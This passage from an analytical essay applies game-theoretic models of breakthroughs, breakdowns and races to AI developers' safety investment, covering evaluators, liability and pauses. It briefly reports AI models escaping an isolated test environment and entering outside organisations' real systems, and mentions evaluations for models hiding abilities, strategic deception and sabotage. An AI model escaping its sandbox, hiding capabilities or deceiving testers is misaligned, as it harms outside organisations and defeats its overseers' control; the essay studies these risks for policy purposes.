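| Does everyone hear of a failure? | Nobody sees failed attempts | Yes | Yes, a disaster affects everyone |
| Who bears the harm? | Each pays only for its own work | The developer that has the incident | Everyone |
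| Model | Breakthrough | Breakdown | Race |
| Do its authors apply it to AI? | No | No | Yes |

### A safety technique that everyone can use

Suppose two developers are each looking for a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is hiding dangerous abilities from its testers. Both think there is a 60% chance that such a method exists. If it does, a full team would take a year on average to find it, at a cost of $20 million. The finder would publish the method at once, so it would be worth $100 million to each developer, whoever found it.

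These are the mathematicians' numbers multiplied by 1,000, so the equilibrium is the same. Each developer starts by funding a third of a team and cuts back as the months pass without a discovery. If they succeed, they take 1.25 years on average, compared with 0.40 years if they coordinated.

The public may lose much more than the developers do. Suppose the method would be worth $10 billion to society. The developers' work falls to zero as their belief approaches 20%. At that point, another year's work by a full team would cost $20 million and have a 13% chance of finding the method. Coordinating would not solve this, because the two developers would still stop when their belief fell to 10%.

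Competition weakens the prediction of slow work. In the model, a developer loses nothing by coming second. In practice the finder might attract customers who care about safety, or use the method for a few months before anyone else. Let this advantage be worth *b*, as a share of the benefit that everyone gets. A developer that waits now risks losing *b*, and the rival effort that leaves it indifferent between working now and later becomes

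V = r[p(1 + b) − α] / [p(α − b)].

When *b* is zero, this is the formula for the two mathematicians. If being first is worth an extra $10 million, each developer starts with 77% of a full team instead of 33%. At about $12 million, both start with full teams. Neither ever has a reason to wait once the extra reaches $20 million, the expected cost of finding a method that exists, so a modest advantage for the finder is enough to remove the procrastination. Both developers still give up too early, when their belief that a method exists falls to 17%, whereas a coordinated pair would continue until it fell to 9%.

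Other private benefits from safety do less to speed up the work, because a developer gets them whoever makes the discovery. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies supply chains in which companies build on other companies' AI models, and it treats safety-related costs much like legal liability for harm. Liability makes a safety method more valuable to a developer, but a rival's published method would reduce that liability just as well. Liability therefore speeds up the work only by making a discovery more valuable to every developer.

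A rival's discovery could also harm a developer, for example by letting the rival release its next product sooner. The situation is then closer to Wu's patent race, in which firms give up too late rather than too early.

The developer that finds a method also has to publish it. If developers published only half their successes, a rival's silence would be weaker evidence that no method exists. A year of full-time work by a rival without an announcement would lower a developer's belief that a method exists from 60% to 51%, instead of to 36%. Waiting would also be less attractive, since the developer that waited might never learn of a rival's success. Each would start with two-thirds of a team, though some of that work might go into finding a method the other already had.

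Developers have reasons to keep a success quiet. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, points out that a safety announcement also gives competitors a clue to how far a developer has got. Ding cites OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence that rivals react to such news. The company began a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough.

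The breakthrough model therefore fits best when a technique gives the developer that finds it little commercial advantage and reveals little about that developer's other work. A test for hidden abilities might meet both conditions. A training method that makes a system safer and more useful would probably give its developer a commercial advantage and reveal more about its other work.

### Incidents that become public

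A developer often cannot tell how dangerous a system is until something goes wrong. If outsiders see the incidents but not the precautions, developers are in a similar position to the chemical companies.

Several incidents of this kind became public in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It describes three cases in which a model reached the internet during a security test and entered an outside organisation's real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, according to Anthropic's later assessment, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions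 a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4.

As in the breakdown model, one developer's incident was evidence about the risk at others, so it was sensible for Anthropic to encourage other labs to carry out similar reviews. An accident in the breakdown model is proof, but this incident was not, so a lab with different AI models or a better-isolated test environment could reasonably conclude that its own risk was lower.

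The news also came late, and only because someone looked for incidents. TechSpot reported that Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. If incidents occur independently at that rate, a developer that reviewed a tenth as many runs would have a 74% chance of finding none.

This affects the model's prediction that the least careful firm becomes the most confident. Under this prediction, an AI developer that has released many systems with few safeguards and seen no incident will be more confident than a cautious rival with the same public record.

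A chemical company that drops its precautions early and has no accident can justifiably become more confident that its process is safe, because it would have known about any accident. A developer that does not read its records lacks this justification, because it could have missed incidents. Suppose a dangerous system causes one incident a year on average, and the developer notices only one incident in ten. If the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its system is dangerous, it should lower that estimate to 47.5% after a year in which it notices no incidents. If it wrongly assumes that it would have noticed every incident, it will lower the estimate to 27%.

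A developer that finds a danger may also decide not to report it. In Ding's model, one lab privately learns whether its system has a dangerous capability and whether its research is well advanced. It can publish proof of the danger so that others can protect themselves, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced systems, so a warning is also evidence that the lab is ahead, and a rival may respond by speeding up.

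An advanced lab has more to lose from this, so it keeps quiet more often. In Ding's numerical example, with no outside reward for reporting, the formulas imply that advanced labs publish 3.4% of their dangerous findings and other labs 5.3%. Both figures are low because proving the danger is expensive. The rival speeds up after 11% of warnings. It would speed up after every warning if the law required labs to report, because a warning would then be a better sign that the lab was ahead.

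Voluntary warnings still make an accident less likely in this model if avoiding the accident is the lab's only reason to give them. The lab would suffer from the accident too, so it gives a warning only when the protection outweighs the added danger from a faster rival. For the breakdown model, this means rivals can infer less from a lab's silence than when every failure is public, and they can infer least from the silence of the most advanced labs.

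### When an accident harms outsiders

In Bonatti and Hörner's model, each firm bears losses only from its own accidents, and the firms take less risk than would be best for them as a group. That conclusion no longer holds if accidents do enough harm to outsiders, and the organisations whose systems the Claude models entered were outsiders.

In the example of the chemical companies, harm to outsiders quickly reverses the conclusion. Suppose an accident costs the company that has it $5 million and costs people outside both companies another *E* million dollars. When everyone's losses are counted, the two companies should drop their precautions only if the odds that the process is dangerous are below 21/(4 + *E*).

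| Harm to outsiders per accident | Dropping precautions is worthwhile if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| $17 million | 50% |
| $40 million | 32% |
| $100 million | 17% |

At the companies' starting belief of 50%, both should keep their precautions indefinitely if an accident costs outsiders more than $17 million. But in equilibrium, both drop them within three years if there is no accident. If that cost exceeds $40 million, a company acting alone will drop its precautions too early even if it is as cautious as any company in the equilibrium.

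The free-riding that delayed useful learning now protects the public, because each company puts off a risk that neither should take. The model may still explain how AI developers' beliefs diverge, because that depends on what they can observe. Its conclusions about how much risk developers should take apply only if they bear most of the damage themselves.

### Races in which safety costs speed

The race models assume the opposite, that one developer's disaster harms everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

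The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at an enmity of 1 a team sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A high µ means ability matters much more than cutting corners.

If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose the same safety level *s*, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to that team. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/2, which gives s = µ/(2e). For *n* teams, s = µ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1.

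If each team knows its own capability *x*, it chooses s = x/(ne − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. A leader ahead by Δ chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
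|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and in these examples having fewer teams does too. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they have less reason to gamble. Public information makes the race more dangerous whenever the top two teams find that they are close. Whether it is worse than private information depends on the case, as the last row shows.

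The three cases differ in what teams know about capabilities. In all of them, teams choose their safety levels without seeing one another's choices, so the model gives no reason for or against showing rivals one's safety work.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins. It models two states developing a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI, and adds a parameter for how decisive a lead is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 65% of the time when this parameter is 6 and 99% of the time when it is 50.

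More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety raises a developer's chance of winning by more. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where decisiveness is above about 6 in the plotted example. In less decisive races, the benefit of developers learning that the gap between them is too wide to be worth competing over outweighs the danger of their learning that it is narrow. Races are still at least as safe when developers don't know even their own capabilities as when they do.

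They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when the United States learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have slowed that race. One case can't establish the general result, but it shows why secrecy about capabilities is not always safer.

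Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness contribute to the risk, as it would if both sides ran dangerous tests along the way. This brings back the free-riding of the joint project, because each side bears the whole slowdown from its own caution but provides only part of the safety that protects them both. If neither side knows any capabilities and enmity is 0.9, their formula gives 45% lower safety when both sides' precautions count equally than when only the winner's count, provided that neither side was already at maximum safety. This version is probably the race model that best fits AI developers that all run risky systems before any of them has won.

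### Races in which rivals can react

In both of these models, competitors choose their level of safety once, but several papers from 2026 let developers respond to one another over time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with statements from January 2026 by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. In the paper's model, two firms develop a technology until each chooses to stop, and stopping is irreversible. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the more advanced firm develops the technology further, and disappears once both have stopped.

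If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but rivalry makes them stop late. With one set of the paper's parameters, and time measured in years, firms that gained no market share by being ahead would stop after 1.0 years, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. When market share depends on being ahead, the last firm stops after 1.9 to 3.5 years, and the chance of disaster is 44% to 78%.

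If each firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped first would lose ground while its unaware rival kept adding to the danger. Faster detection generally helps, but it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. When each firm is also unsure whether the other would ever stop, this temptation can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once.

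*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down development and speed it up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Suppose that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 65% and lowers its rival's by 36%. Suppose also that safety research advances half as fast as the technology can, firms discount at 10% a year, and the risk of disaster is 5% a year whenever technology is ahead of safety. Keeping pace with safety research is then an equilibrium worth 13.3 years of current profit to each firm, while racing is worth only 10. But racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind without stopping the race.

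The better outcome also depends on how soon firms can see their rivals' new models. A company that keeps new models hidden until release can race unnoticed and build a lead. With these numbers, the paper's formula implies that the firms can sustain the slower pace only if hidden models are discovered within about 16 months. If the yearly risk were below 2.5%, no amount of openness would sustain the slower pace, because each firm would rather race.

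Neither paper by Fudenberg and Koh includes a choice of how much to spend on safety research. Both papers model restraint, which is one form of safety effort, and assume that firms don't affect the rate of safety research. In *Racing to the Precipice*, developers choose their level of safety but can't observe and react to their rivals' choices. A model in which AI developers choose their safety spending over time and only partly observe their rivals' spending would have to combine the two approaches.

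In the breakthrough model, adding developers slows work on a shared technique because each leaves it to the others. In a race, adding developers may reduce safety because more of the industry's effort goes into speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The paper itself divides the incentive to race into three parts, which come from impatience, the harm to others that a firm ignores, and the contest for first place. A larger shared reward for safety would not obviously reduce the part that comes from the contest.

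The evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, predict that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that the weakest teams take the most risk when teams know only their own capability. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player race, where unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe option. However, an unsafe choice raised only the player's own risk of a setback, so the experiment does not show whether people would take the same risk if a disaster would also harm their rivals and everyone else.

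## Choosing measures for safety effort that rivals cannot see

By late 2026, outsiders could find out which safety measures the leading AI developers take, but not how much work goes into them. Developers publish frameworks that set out what they will do as their systems become more dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared the common elements of these policies in December 2025. Developers also publish system cards that describe how they tested new models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists what Apollo, an outside evaluator, looked for in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, including strategic deception and sabotage.

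Spending is harder to see. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive. An outsider who doesn't know how much computing power a developer has cannot work out what share of it goes to safety. Independent raters face a similar problem and rely partly on what companies tell them. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) contains OpenAI's own account of which outside groups had tested its models.

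Published evidence can also be weaker than it looks. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its AI automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this argument and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared later. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a no.

Tests of finished models miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company developing it long before release, and that this risk depends heavily on how well the company monitors the model. Outsiders don't see the unreleased model or the monitoring.

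### Letting assessors inside

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and involved four outside organisations.

| Assessor | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
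|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and must confirm what its employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |

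The details come from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will also examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

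METR began an assessment at Anthropic in August, before the team moved in, that gives some idea of what such access can reveal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

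METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which nobody could have learned from that report alone. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

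Whether more visibility improves safety depends on what becomes visible. When developers are searching for a technique they can all use, seeing one another's failed work may discourage them. In the earlier example of a test for hidden abilities, if each developer responded only to its belief about whether such a test exists, it would start with 13% of a team instead of 33%. But the assessors at OpenAI will mostly examine existing models and their safeguards, which is closer to the chemical companies' case.

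Suppose there is a 50% chance that a type of system is dangerous, and that a dangerous one without safeguards causes one noticeable incident a year on average. A developer has used such a system for a year without incident. If the system had no safeguards, rivals should lower their estimate of the chance that the type is dangerous to 27%. If it had safeguards that would have prevented any incident, rivals should keep their estimate at 50%. Rivals who consider the two cases equally likely will arrive at 41%. With an assessor's report on the safeguards, they would know whether to use 27% or 50%.

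In the breakdown model, this information lowers the firms' own costs, but the public may benefit only if it makes the firms more careful. A report that a developer avoided incidents through careful work should make rivals more cautious, while a report that it avoided them without any safeguards may encourage rivals to relax theirs.

METR's November findings are mostly about Anthropic's speed rather than its safety effort. In a close race, such news could lead rivals to put less effort into safety. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to keep other developers from using it to speed up. The concern is reasonable, but the public then has to trust METR for much of the analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI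 in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report and suggests that Congress demand the full version. If legislators kept it confidential, they could check the evidence without rivals seeing it.

Some critics don't think the assessors are independent or powerful enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The August finding shows that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic in public, but not that it could make the company change course.

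OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce, one of the evaluators, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, can say publicly which requests the company declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

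Visibility may also help by letting recruits and customers reward careful developers, an effect the models leave out. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says other companies then become more interested in those practices.

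In terms of the breakthrough model, a reputation for safety is a private reward for acting first, which weakens the temptation to wait for a rival. But recruits can reward only what they can see, so developers may put too much effort into visible practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in. Mowshowitz also objects that to lead in this way, Anthropic has to stay near the front of the capability race, which encourages others to speed up. Amodei had already acknowledged this tension in his essay, arguing that a company can pull others along more forcefully when it is in the lead.

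### Delaying the next model

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

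If the safety work takes longer, Anthropic can start training later, so it loses time rather than the whole reward. This delay is similar to the gates that Zhang describes in product development, where a project has to meet a standard before it can continue. Neither measure works like the deadline for the two mathematicians, who would lose their reward if they missed it.

A gate can still speed up safety work. If Anthropic really will not train the next model until it meets the new standard, it loses a week of its lead for every week the safety work is unfinished. That gives it a reason to move people from capability research to safety, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post reads the essay as saying that Anthropic is doing so. But the company could also be tempted to protect its lead by lowering the standard. Outsiders would need an assessor to tell them what the standard was and whether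 Anthropic had met it.

Free-riding is not the main obstacle here, because Anthropic cannot leave the protection of its own weights to a rival. The delay mainly gives it time for work it has to do anyway. The 14-day wait is even less like a deadline, because it ends whether or not anyone has found a problem. It postpones capability research and gives the company a chance to examine a model before relying on it.

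A delay helps more when more of the work actually stops. Suppose, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, that safety research advances half as fast as the technology does at full speed. In a year of uninterrupted development, the gap between them would grow by 26 weeks of full-speed progress. If technology development stopped completely for six weeks of that year while safety research continued, the gap would grow by 20 weeks.

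However, Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so progress does not stop. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. On that estimate, the gap in the example would still grow by more than 25 weeks.

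Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it slowly only if negotiations failed. Lifland was responding to Amodei, who considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. Amodei instead wants legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

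The race models support part of each argument. A developer that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals without ending the danger, as Amodei fears. But if the risk comes from everyone's technology advancing faster than safety research, a short delay at one company does little to reduce it, even though the delay hurts the company.

Also on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going beyond a limit. This proposal comes closer to an incentive for safety work, because developers would gain permission to continue by completing it.

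Developers would be tempted to leave the work to one another if one developer's safeguards were enough to lift the limit for all of them. Requiring each developer to qualify separately would give the first to do so a lead, and even a modest lead can remove the reason to wait. But a developer that could keep its lead by hiding its method would be less willing to publish it. A rule could require developers to publish their methods in exchange for permission to continue, although a longer head start would then mean a longer wait before others became safer.

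The developers would also have to agree on how to measure their models' ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models more capable in other ways, such as more reinforcement learning. A poor measure could be worse than none if it made developers appear to be slowing down when they were not.

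### Sharing the losses

For the chemical companies, insurance with the right payments produced the coordinated outcome without anyone having to monitor their precautions. AI developers could set up a similar pool, in which every member helped pay for an incident at any one of them. But in the breakdown model, such insurance works by making firms more willing to take risks, so a pool that covered only the developers' own losses could make the public less safe.

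Liability works in the opposite direction because it makes a developer pay for the harm it causes to outsiders. In the chemical example, suppose each company had to pay for all of that harm in addition to its own $5 million. At the starting belief of 50%, both companies would then keep their precautions indefinitely if an accident cost outsiders more than $7 million.

If we count everyone's losses, however, the threshold is $17 million. Between the two figures, companies with full liability are too cautious, because each bears the whole cost of an accident while the other benefits from the warning. An insurance pool could correct this, so the two measures complement each other, provided that liability comes first. With full liability and the right payments between the companies, each would take precautions exactly when the benefits to everyone justified the cost.

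How well liability motivates companies to take precautions depends on whether they can pay for the harm they cause. If each of the two companies could cover at most $5 million of the harm to outsiders, both would eventually drop their precautions at a starting belief of 50%, even if an accident did $100 million of damage. The worst accidents that people fear from AI would cost far more than any developer is worth, so liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent them.

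The kind of liability also matters. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a court has to find out how much care a company took, which is the hidden effort that nobody needed to observe under the insurance scheme. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careful, so the court would not have to judge its precautions, though it would still have to establish that the company's system caused the harm.

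Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability but does not think liability is enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, because developers' incentives do not match the public's. The chemical example supports their view for very large accidents. For smaller ones, liability has the advantage that legislators do not have to decide in advance which precautions developers should take.

Liability and insurance also affect what developers report. A developer that expects to pay for an incident has a reason to hide it, or not to look for one. An insurance pool that compensated members for incidents would give them a reason to report them, at least if the payment exceeded the damage to their reputation. Members would have to verify the losses, and they might argue over whether an event was an incident at all. The cost of a chemical plant accident is fairly easy to establish, but it is much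 harder to put a price on an incident in which a model gets into another organisation's computers and leaves without doing any obvious damage.

### Using an intermediary

Private advice from a trusted mediator helped the chemical companies only slightly, because matching their dates would lower their costs by only about 1%. An intermediary for AI developers would probably be more useful for passing on information about incidents or confirming that rivals had slowed down.

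METR already does some of this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR then published an assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside these companies. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had set out the plan to assess each company and combine the results into an industry-wide report.

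A combined industry report lets readers learn about shared dangers without seeing everything each company disclosed. For example, if three developers have found the same weakness in their monitoring, a fourth should check for it too, and doesn't need to know which rivals were affected. The report is less useful for deciding whether a particular rival has kept a promise.

Confirming that a rival has slowed down may be the more valuable service. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, firms can sustain a slower pace only if they discover one another's hidden models within about 16 months. An assessor that works inside several companies could discover such a model much sooner, but it would have to be free to tell the others. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only OpenAI model but cannot publish any results about it. An assessor could instead be allowed to confirm only whether a company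 had trained a model above an agreed size, which would reveal much less about how the company had built the model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers founded in 2023, most closely resembles the trade association that Bonatti and Hörner had in mind. Its members share an interest in learning about dangers to themselves. But a mediator that serves only the firms would help them reduce their own costs, and in the breakdown model that can mean taking risks sooner. People outside the industry would have reason to prefer a state institute, which could take into account harm that the firms do not bear.

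A state institute could also have legal powers that METR lacks. Gyges objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This matters less for a mediator like Bonatti and Hörner's, whose advice the companies want to follow. The objection is much stronger for an evaluator, because a developer that gains by racing has no such reason to accept bad news.

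Companies would also have to trust a state institute with their secrets. A developer might not tell a government about a dangerous ability if it feared the government would use the ability or share it with a favoured competitor. METR has less of this problem, but it depends on keeping the confidence of every company it assesses. An institute that would halt a developer's work after any warning could also receive fewer warnings, much as partners stop reporting to Campbell and colleagues' moderator if a report would end their search too early. The institute would then need its own access to the developer's records.
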